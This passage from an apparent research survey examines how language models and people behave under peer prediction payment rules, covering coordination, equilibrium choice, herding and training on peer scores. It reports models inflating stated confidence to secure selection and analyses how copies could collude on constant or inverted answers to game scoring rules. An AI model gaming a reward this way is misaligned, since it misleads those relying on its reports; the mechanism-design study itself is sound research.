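People agreed little when they simply picked and much more when rewarded for agreeing, while the models agreed nearly as much without a reward as with one. Moving from "pick" to "coordinate" raised the index by 0.98 for people in Nottingham, but by only 0.29 for the Llama models and 0.15 for the Qwen models. Most of the models' success therefore came from preferences they already shared.

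The table's figures for models come from combining answers within one family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed seven models from three families, agreement was lower, and people in Nottingham clearly did better than the models at guessing and coordinating. In one of the odder mismatches, most people in Nottingham who were guessing another player's choice among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 picked 2000. Many models preferred 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

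Aharon and colleagues ran two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not reliably improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models chose whichever came first almost every time. The models often explained that another language model would probably do the same. This would work if both players saw the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled them.

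Incentives affect answers more when questions have no list of options. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching a partner, and a third earned one for differing. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time with no incentive, 72% when matching was rewarded and 27% when differing was rewarded. For people the figures were 14%, 31% and 4%.

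Some of the models' answers changed in ways that shared habits can't explain. Only 6% of answers to the number question were "1" when nothing depended on matching, but this rose to 79% when matching was rewarded. The models seem to have chosen an answer that would stand out to a partner, though not all of them did. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself more than 90% of the time under all three instructions, including the one that rewarded differing, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less when matching was rewarded than when it wasn't.

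Ballestero and colleagues also varied what they told each model about its partner. Describing the partner as an identical copy or as "another person" changed the model's written reasoning but had little effect on how often the answers matched. Pairing different models had a larger effect. With no incentive to match, agreement averaged 36% across all pairs of models, still well above the human figure.

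A smaller test from 2025, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies. Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Overall scores were modest, with the best model, GPT-5, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four. The test never ran the prompts without the reward, so it can't distinguish deliberate matching from shared habits.

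These results have limited implications for peer prediction games because none of the players had a private signal. To match the other player in such a game, a model could always give the same answer, or it could treat reporting what it saw as the obvious strategy for both players.

### The best-paid equilibrium and the safer one

Models may also choose between equilibria by their payoffs. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game with two agents, each of which must choose an option for its own case. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so it has to pay a query cost and give up a small reward for doing local work. It can then post a warning. If agents always pass on what they learn and heed warnings, the first choice has these payoffs for each agent:

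| | Partner queries | Partner works locally |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent works locally | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both querying and both working locally are equilibria. Mutual querying pays more, but an agent who queries alone does badly. If the partner queries with probability *q*, querying gains 0.05 in that case and loses 0.45 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if

0.05*q* ≥ 0.45 × (1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 0.90

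Despite this demanding threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol queried every time and Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time. Fable 5 usually chose the safer option, querying 27% of the time and earning the local reward 71% of the time. Several smaller open-weight models almost never queried. Muse Spark 1.1 queried 51% of the time and Nemotron-3 Ultra 44%, but choosing valid actions at random produced a rate of 56%, so these results are weak evidence of which equilibrium the two models preferred.

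Malenfant then raised the query cost from its usual value of 0.10. Above 0.15, mutual querying is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by switching to local work. Mutual querying still gives both agents a higher payoff than mutual local work until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol still queried 70% of the time at 0.30 and stopped almost entirely at 0.40. Opus also switched over roughly this range. Both models behaved as if they had compared the payoffs when both agents make the same choice, rather than finding the best response to the partner's choice.

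Another explanation is that querying is the helpful thing to do. Malenfant tested this by replacing the partner with a program that always queries and varying how much of the team's reward went to the model. Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly, never querying when doing so slightly lowered its payoff and always querying when doing so slightly raised it. Opus queried in 46% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and they sometimes wrote that they accepted the loss to keep the partner from an unsafe choice.

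Compared with the advice game, this is better evidence that some models will knowingly act against a stated payoff, but it concerns helping a partner rather than telling the truth. The behavior also depends heavily on the setting, since Fable mostly declined to query in the full game.

### When models can see their peers' answers

Players in a one-shot game don't see each other's reports, but an experimenter might reveal them between rounds. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had models answer a multiple-choice question alone and then again after seeing a peer's answer, which the researchers had chosen. The models switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the answer they had ranked second, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer they had thought least likely.

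Models switched answers more readily when they were less confident in their own. The switching rate was 69% on a set of questions about global opinion and 9% on a set of school science questions. With several peers, models switched more often if the prompt listed those who disagreed before those who agreed. On factual questions, switching to a plausible alternative tended to lower accuracy.

Cho and colleagues studied how models change their minds about the right answer. In peer prediction with assigned signals, a model told "you received x" can be certain that it received x, whatever its peers say. If it reports y after seeing others report y, it is probably doing so because y now has a better chance of matching, rather than because it doubts its signal. The switching rates in that study are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in these games, though they are more relevant when the signal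 is the model's own uncertain judgement.

### What to expect under each payment rule

These predictions are inferences from other games. The evidence suggests four ways a model might choose its report, and they lead to different results. The figures come from the numerical example.

| How the model chooses | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh or correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its signal out of habit | Truth | Truth |
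| Asks what pays best if everybody does the same | A constant answer, for 1 instead of 0.63 | Truth, for 0.125 instead of 0 |
| Looks for the answer a peer would find obvious | A constant answer, if one option stands out more than honesty does | The same, if it overlooks the subtraction |
| Works out the best reply to the peer it expects | Truth, if it is 75% to 85% sure that the peer is honest | Truth, if the peer is likelier to be honest than to invert |

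Under output agreement, the habit of honesty conflicts with the aim of matching the peer, so different models would probably choose different strategies. Sol's behaviour in Malenfant's game suggests that it would give a constant answer. It queried even though that required 90% confidence in its partner, whereas under output agreement the constant answer becomes the better choice once there is a roughly 15% to 25% chance that the peer always gives it. However, the choice with the highest reward in Malenfant's game was also the helpful one, while giving the constant answer under output agreement means misreporting, which may deter some models.

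Copies of one model could profit from ignoring their signals without coordinating perfectly. If each copy reports x with probability *r*, whatever it saw, two copies match with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². This reaches 0.63 when *r* is about 0.76, so copies that each report x about three-quarters of the time earn about as much as honest players. The copies that Ballestero and colleagues tested matched 72% of the time with far more than two answers to choose from, so this much coordination seems achievable. Different models would find it harder to coordinate because they agree less about which option stands out.

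The constant answer would probably be whichever option the prompt made prominent. In the candy game, people settled on the more common candy after seeing many rounds of reports. A model playing once has no such history, and a small difference in frequency, 55% against 45%, may affect its answer less than which option comes first.

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, everybody earns the highest payoff when all report honestly, or equally when all invert their signals. A model that compares what everybody earns under each strategy should be honest, since it has no obvious reason to prefer inversion, and so should a model that simply repeats its signal. Truthful reports should therefore be at least as common as under output agreement. The same holds for correlated agreement, which is the same rule here. The main risk is that a model accounts for the reward for agreement but not the penalty. It might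 then give a constant answer, which earns nothing on average.

A preference for the first option could make this prediction wrong. Experimenters often change the order of the options from task to task to cancel out such preferences. If both players see the same order on each task, "report the first option" becomes an easy way to coordinate that splits the tasks evenly, and following it earns four times as much as honesty. Shuffling the options separately for each player makes the same habit equivalent to reporting at random, which earns 0.

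### Habit or equilibrium

If two models play under output agreement and both report their signals every time, their behaviour matches the truthful equilibrium. This doesn't show that either model chose that equilibrium, or even considered what the other would do.

There are simpler explanations for honest reports. A model could ignore the payment rule and still look perfectly honest by repeating the signal in its prompt. Developers also train models to be truthful, and that training may carry over to a game with no real stakes. Fable's choices in Malenfant's second experiment show that a model can fully understand a payoff and still choose for other reasons.

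A buyer who only wants the signals needs to know why a model reports honestly only if the peer or the payments might change. If the peer always says x, a model that is honest out of habit still reports its signal, while a model that chooses the best reply switches to x. The buyer could save the cost of the payment rule and simply ask a model that is honest out of habit, but switching to a flat fee might end honesty that depends on the payments.

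Constant answers raise the same doubt, because the uninformative equilibrium and a simple bias produce identical reports. A model that always reports x may do so because that strategy scores best, or just because x is the first option listed.

If enough models are honest out of habit, a model that cares only about its payoff should also be honest when it plays against them. In a group with only these two kinds of model, every report would then be truthful, though only the payoff-driven models would be responding to the payments. In the numerical example, a payoff-driven model should be honest under output agreement whenever at least 85% of its possible peers are honest, even if all the rest give the same constant answer.

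## How much of the payment rule the player is told

People can learn a payment rule from experience by noticing which reports earn them money. A model that answers a single prompt never receives the payment, so it can respond only to the description of the rule in the prompt. The amount of detail in that description is therefore part of the incentive.

### Five levels of explicitness

The table gives a sample sentence for each of five levels. Each sentence would come after the part of the prompt that describes the situation and states which signal the player received.

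| What the player learns | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about payment | "Report x or y." | The same |
| An assurance | "You will earn the most by reporting the signal you received." | The same |
| A verbal rule | "You earn a point if your report matches the other player's." | "You gain a point if your reports on a shared task match, and lose a point if your reports on two different tasks match." |
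| A formula or payoff table | "Payment = 1 if the reports are equal, otherwise 0." | "Payment = *M* − *N*. *M* is 1 if the reports on the shared task are equal, *N* is 1 if the reports on different tasks are equal, and each is otherwise 0." |
| The payoffs of the main equilibria | "If you both report your signals, or both report the opposite, you average 0.63 each. If you both always say x, or both always say y, you get 1 each." | "If you both report your signals, or both report the opposite, you average 0.125 each. If you both always say x, or both always say y, you get 0 each." |

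If the prompt doesn't mention payment, the player has no financial reason to misreport or to be honest. An assurance gives the player a reason to be honest, but the wording is the same for both rules, so the player can't respond to the difference between them.

The assurance is more misleading under output agreement. Honesty pays best there if the peer is honest, but two players who always say x earn 1 each, compared with 0.63 if both are honest. The assurance is therefore false if the reader takes it to mean that no other way of playing pays more. An experimenter could make it accurate by adding "as long as the other player does the same", but a careful reader might then wonder what happens if the other player doesn't. Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, the assurance holds whenever the peer is more likely to be honest than to invert.

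The verbal rule is enough for a player to see the weakness of output agreement, which is that two players who always say x will always match and be paid. Seeing that honesty is also an equilibrium is harder, because the player has to calculate how likely the peer is to have seen the same signal and check that this probability is above one half for both signals. The player can't do this if the prompt leaves out the signal probabilities.

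Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, a reader who understands the whole verbal rule can see that two players who always say x gain a point and then lose it. The reader can also see roughly why the rule rewards honesty, since two people looking at the same thing should agree more often than two people looking at different things. But a reader who notices only the reward for matching will reason as if the rule were output agreement.

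A formula or table adds little under output agreement. Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, a full payoff table has a row for each pair of reports the player could give and a column for each pair the peer could give. Every row contains one 1, one −1 and two 0s, so with the table alone the player has no reason to prefer any report. The player must combine the table with the signal probabilities to see an advantage in honesty.

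A player who is told the equilibrium payoffs doesn't have to work them out. If it picks the equilibrium with the highest payoff, it will give a constant answer under output agreement and report honestly under Dasgupta–Ghosh, unless the mention of inversion leads it to invert its reports instead. The list doesn't include the payoffs when the two players choose different strategies, so it is a poor guide for a player who is unsure what its peer will do.

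Examples in the instructions can also change the game. Under output agreement, an example such as "if you both say x, you each earn a point" makes x the obvious constant answer, which removes the uncertainty that helps keep players honest. Swapping x and y in the example separately for each player would prevent the players from sharing that hint.

### When seeing the incentives made people less truthful

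Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that under a well-regarded payment rule, people reported less truthfully when they could see that the truth pays.

About 60 students took part in each treatment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn at random. The screen showed the students the chance that it had picked the red one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to state that chance. The researchers knew the right answer, and the students only had to repeat what they had read, much like a model whose prompt contains its signal.

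The payment was a chance of winning $8. A student who reported probability *q* for red won with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is 0.8, an honest student wins with probability 0.96 when the urn is red and 0.36 when it is blue, or 0.84 overall. A student who reports 0.7 wins with probability 0.91 when the urn is red and 0.51 when it is blue, or 0.83 overall. Honest reporting gives the highest chance of winning, but a small misreport lowers it only slightly.

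In every treatment, the instructions said that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The treatments differed in what else the students saw.

| What students saw besides the assurance | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more about the payment rule | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chances of winning for each possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
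| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

When students saw the chances of winning, their false reports tended to lie between the true chance and 50%. A report of 50% guarantees a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked, and several students said they had chosen it for that reason. With the calculator, false reports no longer tended towards 50%, so some students had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. But Danz and colleagues also showed students the pairs of chances without asking for a belief, and most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

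They conclude that a payment rule should pass two practical tests as well as the theoretical one: learning about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people should pick the supposedly best option when shown only the incentives. Output agreement seems likely to fail both, judging by how many players in the candy game moved to constant answers when they could see the payment table.

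The comparison is limited because the students were not playing against anyone and their rule had no second equilibrium, so every false report lowered their chance of winning. Under output agreement, a player who studies the table and switches to a constant answer may be making the best available choice, so a similar rise in false reports could reflect good reasoning rather than a mistake.

The result is more worrying for Dasgupta–Ghosh, where truth-telling is among the best-paid equilibria but a constant answer can be safer. Paying by lottery is supposed to remove the appeal of the safer answer. The students were also paid by lottery, yet many of them accepted a lower overall chance of winning in exchange for one that varied less. Their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who did this.

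### Assuring people that honesty pays

Many surveys assure respondents that truthful answers are rewarded but don't explain the payment rule. *Capitalizing on the (False) Consensus Effect* (Schmidt, 2019) calls this "faith-based implementation", and *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) calls it the "intimidation method". Several surveys that used the Bayesian Truth Serum told respondents only that the scoring method came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded telling the truth. The full formula is hard to explain to a layperson, and the students' behaviour suggests that explaining it might not have helped.

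Schmidt objects that people who don't understand a rule may think they know better than the experimenter and try to game the rule. The experimenter can't see this and so can't correct for it. People who do understand the rule may still doubt that others will be honest. Explaining the rule addresses the first concern but not the second, and under output agreement it could give people a new reason to doubt others' honesty.

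If honesty rises after an assurance, the payments may not be the cause, because the assurance also reveals what the experimenter hopes people will do. The same assurance might raise honesty just as much without any payments.

Schmidt tested a rule that openly asks people to coordinate. Sixty participants read about an experiment in which one person proposed how to split some money and another accepted or rejected the offer. They estimated how often people had made or accepted particular offers, and earned more the closer they came to the group's answer. They then gave their own best estimates and were paid for accuracy. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.90, and half of the pairs differed by at most three percentage points. People who gave their own best estimates twice changed their answers by about as much.

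Asking people to match one another therefore doesn't always lead to a constant answer. But these participants had all read the same description, so each person's honest estimate was a sensible guess at what others would say. Players in the binary game know that their peers may have seen a different signal.

### Peer betting as a rule simple enough to explain

Baillon and colleagues argue for choosing a rule that people can understand. In peer betting, the experimenter announces an expected share of yes answers. Someone who answers yes earns the actual share minus the expected share, and someone who answers no earns the reverse. If everybody gives the same answer, the experimenter cancels all the bets.

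In the numerical example, the expected share of x is 0.45. In a large group of honest players, someone who sees x expects 58.9% of the others to report x, and so expects to earn 0.139 by reporting it. Someone who sees y expects 33.6% to report x, and so expects to earn 0.114 by reporting y. Honest players earn 0.125 on average, the same as under Dasgupta–Ghosh. Baillon and colleagues show that players earn 0 in all the uninformative equilibria, where everybody reports x, everybody reports y or everybody randomises at the expected rate.

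But the bets are cancelled only if everyone gives the same report. Suppose that 80% of a large group always say x and the rest are honest. About 89% of reports will then be x. Players who always say x will earn 0.44 on average, while honest players will lose 0.02. If the dishonest players always say x, a player who has seen y should be honest only if at least 83% of the group is. If they always say y, a player who has seen x should be honest only if at least 76% of the group is. These requirements are about as strict as those under output agreement. Dasgupta–Ghosh avoids the problem by subtracting the agreement that actually occurs across tasks, whereas peer betting subtracts a share fixed in advance. A careful reader of the peer betting rule could notice this weakness too.

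In the two-box experiment, which Lehmann also describes, 210 American students could earn a clue in each of ten rounds by counting the zeros in a grid. Compared with a flat fee, paying for accuracy raised the share of grids completed by 23 percentage points, and peer betting raised it by 14 to 16 points. Students who had a clue usually followed it under all three schemes, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Under peer betting, students who skipped the clue chose the two boxes, as a group, in roughly the announced proportions, as in the randomised equilibrium.

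A second experiment gave people a mild reason to lie. In autumn 2020, 642 students in Britain said whether they had recently been in situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. One group received a flat fee, a second received a flat fee and saw the previous week's answers, and a third bet on whether that week's share of admissions would be higher or lower than the previous week's. When the questions asked whether a situation had happened at least once, the betting group's admission rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the flat-fee group's in the first week and 8 to 9 points higher in the second. Seeing the earlier answers without betting made no clear difference. When the questions said "at least twice", betting had no effect.

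Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as greater honesty, which is plausible, but nobody could check the answers. In the first week, the shares that people bet against came from a survey with a flat fee, so anyone who expected betting to bring out more admissions had a reason to answer "true" whatever they had done. Everyone who bet saw how the bets worked, so neither experiment shows whether explaining the rule did better than an assurance would have.

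### Stating a payoff to a language model

Models can respond strongly when a prompt states what a report will earn. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studies a system of six models, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model proposes search results and says how confident it is that they are relevant, and the system uses the results of the two most confident models.

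The researchers held each model's results, evidence and original confidence fixed, then asked it to state its confidence again under three conditions. The first was a neutral request, the second stated a benefit for being selected, and the third added a Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for relevant, 0 for irrelevant).

| Condition | Change in confidence from the neutral request | Models that rose from below the selection cutoff to above it |
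|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Same benefit, plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Each condition produced 1,200 reports, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two increases, 0.196 to 0.249 and 0.053 to 0.088, do not overlap. Since the neutral condition also asked the models to repeat their confidence, the increases can't come from the repetition alone.

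The score reduced the exaggeration even though exaggerating to secure selection still increased a model's expected payoff. Selection was worth 1, while overstating confidence by *d* lowered the score by *d*² on average, which is less than 1 because *d* is less than 1. Models that maximized their expected payoff would therefore have exaggerated more often than these did.

In another test, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report without marking the best one. With the same benefit and Brier score, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, up from 51.6%. Under two rules that made honesty the best choice by cancelling the benefit of selection, 2.1% and 0.8% did. These models could also see the competing reports, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. Still, listing the payoffs seems to have moved the models towards whatever the rule rewarded, including honesty.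 The students in the urn experiment, by contrast, moved away from honesty even though it paid best.

If the same pattern held in a binary peer prediction game, more explicit instructions would lead to more constant answers under output agreement and more honest answers under Dasgupta–Ghosh. This is only an inference, because a model that exaggerates its confidence doesn't have to guess which constant answer a peer will choose, and confidence is easier to revise than a signal stated in the prompt.

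The description of a rule can matter even when the incentives stay the same. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Two versions of the prompt used the same rules and payments. One described the auction in the usual way, and the other told each model to treat its bid as the point at which it would drop out while a clock raised the price.

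| Model | Bids within 2% of true value, usual description | Bids within 2% of true value, clock description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 37% |

People bid more truthfully when they read the clock description, but only one of these three models did. Shah and colleagues point out that Claude's average error still fell slightly, because it stopped overbidding and bid a little too low. They suggest that Gemini had little room to improve, which might explain a lack of change but not a fall from 62% to 37%. All three models are now old, but the experiment shows that a description that helps people can make a model less truthful. Researchers would therefore need to test several wordings of a peer prediction rule.

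Describing the equilibrium to a model can also change how it plays. The hint about intervals did this in the advice game that Hasani Balyani and colleagues studied. A list of equilibrium payoffs might similarly lead a model to a strategy it would not have found from the payment rule alone.

### Understanding, expectations and recognition

If more detailed instructions change a model's reports by helping it understand the incentive, it should give constant answers more often under output agreement and honest answers more often under Dasgupta–Ghosh. If it becomes more honest under both rules, it is probably responding to something other than the incentive.

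A model trained to follow instructions may treat "you will earn the most by reporting your signal" much like "please report your signal", and report truthfully because the prompt seems to ask for it. An experimenter could test this by comparing a prompt that uses the first sentence with one that uses the second and doesn't mention payment. Other instructions can encourage a model to treat its answer as a move in a game, as when Shah and colleagues told every bidder that its top priority was to maximise expected profit. A detailed payoff table may have the same effect, since a player might assume it is meant to be used.

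A model may also recognise the game from its training data and give the textbook answer. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to them. When the auction used a rising clock, it stated the best strategy at the outset instead of playing through the steps. It's impossible to tell from its bids whether it worked out the strategy or remembered it.

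Remembering the peer prediction literature could mislead a model. It might recall that honesty is an equilibrium under output agreement but overlook that constant answers pay more, or recall that the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism rewards honesty but miss a change that reverses the incentive. The earlier example, in which two players draw balls from one bag without replacement, contains such a change, because a player with an honest peer earns more by inverting its signal. A model that understood the payments and cared only about them would invert, while a model that relied on the textbook result or was honest out of habit would report its signal.

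## Repeated play and training on peer scores

In repeated play, a player can reach an equilibrium without understanding the payment rule, by choosing more often the actions that have earned high payments. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on both the rule and the player's initial strategy. Training a language model on peer scores is a process of this kind.

### Drift in a large population

*Replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, describes the process in a simple form. Each member of a large population follows a fixed strategy, and now and then some members switch to one that earns more. The share of the population using a strategy changes at the rate

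share × (what the strategy earns − what the population earns on average)

Suppose output agreement determines the scores in the numerical example, and 80% of players are honest while 20% always report y. Honest players average 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.614, and the others average 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.64. Players therefore switch away from honesty, which lowers its average score further, until everybody always reports y. If 90% are honest at the start, honest players average 0.622 and the others 0.595, so honesty spreads to the whole population. The tipping point is 85%, which corresponds to the equilibrium in the earlier table where players report y after y, and x after x with probability 0.85.

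The *basin of attraction* of truth-telling is the set of starting mixes from which the population ends up honest. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes used its size as a rough measure of how likely and how stable honesty would be in repeated play. They began with invented two-signal settings. In one, honest players match 75% of the time, more often than in the numerical example, but populations that started at least half honest could still end up giving a constant answer under output agreement.

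The scoring rule of Miller and colleagues had the same problem. Jurca and Faltings's design gives unanimous reports a score of zero, but populations still settled close to a constant answer. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, populations converged to truth-telling from every starting mix of honest players and players who give a constant answer. If a share *h* of the population is honest, honest players score 0.125*h* on average and the others score 0, so the honest share always grows, but slowly when *h* is small. A population that starts 1% honest takes about ten times as long to become half honest as one that starts 10% honest.

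Shnayder and colleagues then used the course-grading data described earlier. For each of 104 questions, they estimated how strongly two graders' impressions were correlated, drew 100 random starting mixes of strategies, and counted how many led to honest grading. The strategies included giving a constant grade, raising or lowering every grade by one, and merging neighbouring grades.

- Output agreement had small basins.
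- Correlated agreement had the most reliably large ones.
- The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, extended unchanged to longer grading scales, had basins of widely varying size, because neighbouring grades often go together.
- A logarithmic relative of the Peer Truth Serum rivalled correlated agreement only when a very large number of people graded each piece of work. It did less well with three.

Only nine of the 104 questions had two possible grades, so this part of the study provides little direct evidence about the binary game. Shnayder and colleagues also treated the students' actual grades as honest in their estimates, and they left out inversion, which they considered unnatural. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, inversion would take over any population in which it started out more common than honesty.

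The random starting mixes matter most for language models, because models trained to be truthful would not start from a random mix. In the numerical example, output agreement would lead all copies of a model to report their signals if more than 85% of them did so at the start.

### Learning from running totals

Luck affects two players who learn from their own results in a way that it doesn't affect a large population. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies such a pair under a round-by-round version of correlated agreement. A player's current report earns 1 if it matches the peer's report on the same task and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on the previous task.

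Theorists often assume that learning players have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run a player earns on average at least as much as the best single strategy would have earned against the same peer reports. This assumption does not guarantee honesty. If two players always say x, each earns 1 − 1 = 0 in every round. Any other strategy would also have earned 0, so neither player has regret, even though their reports tell the buyer nothing. Feng and colleagues prove that for every payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, there are no-regret players who settle on a sequence of reports in advance and ignore their signals.

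Their positive result concerns players who track how much each of four strategies would have earned so far: telling the truth, inverting it, always reporting x and always reporting y. The probability of using a strategy next depends only on these four totals. The rule must treat the strategies alike, never give a strategy with a lower total a higher probability, and choose the one with the highest total almost every time once its lead is large. *Multiplicative weights* meets these requirements by making each strategy's probability proportional to *e* raised to a positive multiple of its total. *Follow the perturbed leader*, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest, also meets them if the noise is suitable.

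If two players of this kind receive positively correlated signals, then with probability 1 they eventually settle permanently into either both reporting truthfully or both inverting their signals. The argument uses two facts about the totals.

1. "Always x" gains 1 whenever the peer says x and loses 1 for it in the following round. Its total therefore never leaves the range from −1 to 1, and the same is true of "always y".
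2. Exactly one of truth and inversion matches any given report, so their totals always add up to zero. Whenever honesty is behind, inversion is ahead.

A constant answer can therefore never build up a lead over both honesty and inversion. If one player leans towards honesty and the other towards inversion, both tend to lose points until one of them switches. Once both have a large total for the same strategy, each player's use of it makes it rewarding for the other.

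The proof also requires the chance of straying from the leading strategy to fall quickly enough as that strategy's lead grows. Feng and colleagues added this condition in a later revision, after a reader found a problem with the published theorem. Without this condition, the chance of using the shared strategy still tends to 1, but occasional stray reports might never stop. Their simulations don't test the theorem, because the simulated signals don't satisfy its assumptions.

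The players in the theorem must see their peer's reports, as well as their own payoffs, to work out what other strategies would have earned. They also have no reason to prefer truth to inversion, so chance determines which one they end up playing. A language model's habit of honesty would probably make truth more likely, although the theorem doesn't cover players who start with a preference.

### Three judges and a determinant

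*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* adjusts language models' reports with an algorithm closely related to multiplicative weights. The three judges, which the paper calls discriminators, are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two DeepSeek models of about the same size. Each judge's private signal is its assessment of whether another model's answer is right.

The payment rule splits the tasks into two groups. For each group and each pair of judges, a two-by-two table counts how often the judges gave each combination of labels. The *determinant* of the table is

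(both say right × both say wrong) − (only one says right × only the other says right)

The payment for a pair of judges is the product of the two groups' determinants, and a judge's total is the sum of these payments over its peers. Suppose each group has four tasks, and in each group the judges agree on "right" twice and on "wrong" twice. Both determinants are 4, so the payment is 16. If one judge always says "right", two of the four counts in each group are zero, so both determinants and the payment are zero.

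This score is closely related to the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. With the probabilities of the numerical example in place of counts, the determinant is 0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185² = 0.0625, which is the covariance behind the Dasgupta–Ghosh payments. Multiplying the determinants of two groups squares this value, so the expected payment is never negative. But squaring also removes the minus sign that penalizes a lone inverter, so a judge who reverses every label among honest peers earns as much as an honest judge. The paper calls truth a dominant strategy, and no strategy earns more, whatever the peers do. But inversion always ties with truth, and every strategy ties at 0 if the peers give constant answers.

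*Online mirror descent* adjusts the judges' probabilities of labelling each answer "right" or "wrong". For each label, the algorithm estimates how fast the judge's payment would rise as that label became more likely, multiplies this by a small learning rate, and multiplies the label's probability by *e* raised to the result. It then rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 1. The experiments ran ten of these steps on eight tasks, with a learning rate of 0.1. At that rate, one step moves a judge from 50% to 52.5% likely to say "right" if its payment rises one unit faster for "right" than for "wrong".

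According to the paper's convergence theorem, the judges reach the game's unique equilibrium, which is truthful. But constant answers and joint inversion are also equilibria under this score, so the truthful equilibrium can be unique only within a limited region. The paper confines the judges to policies close to a truthful one and assumes that the payment has a single peak in that region. The theorem therefore describes how nearly honest judges become fully honest, but gives no reason to expect that judges starting elsewhere would do the same.

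The experiments compared the judges' majority vote with four other ways of choosing answers to questions on school science (ARC), a broad range of subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Test | Best comparison method | Qwen judge alone, before adjustment | Majority vote after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
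| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 16.1% | 22.5% |

The paper stresses the gains over the comparison methods, about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. But the Qwen judge alone already beat all of those methods on three of the four tests, and the gains over that judge are smaller, about 4 and 8 points. On ARC-Challenge, the two DeepSeek judges rose from below 60% to about 86% while Qwen rose by only 2 points, so much of the improvement may be weaker judges moving towards a stronger one. The result on GPQA is still below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

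In these experiments, the models answered ordinary question prompts, and the algorithm changed the label probabilities from outside. No judge chose between equilibria.

### Helping a small model predict the others

In the rule of Qiu and colleagues, a model called the expert reads the question and estimates how likely one model's answer is (the target's), first without and then with another model's answer (the source's) in view. The source's score is

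log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

In the numerical example, with natural logarithms and an expert who knows the prior, two reports of x score log(0.589 / 0.45) = 0.27, two reports of y score 0.19, and a mismatch scores −0.29. Honest players score 0.032 on average.

The theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty assumes that the expert is also a player. The expert earns a reward for accurate predictions, so in equilibrium its predictions reflect how the others behave. If they always say x, it predicts x with certainty both times, and the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

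The result changes if the expert doesn't adapt and still expects the usual mixture of honest reports when everybody says x. Each player then scores 0.27 every time, more than eight times the honest average. With a fixed prior built into the expert, the rule closely resembles that of Miller and colleagues and has the same high-scoring constant equilibrium. The experiments used fixed experts like this. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems address a model that deceives alone and leave collusion as an open question.

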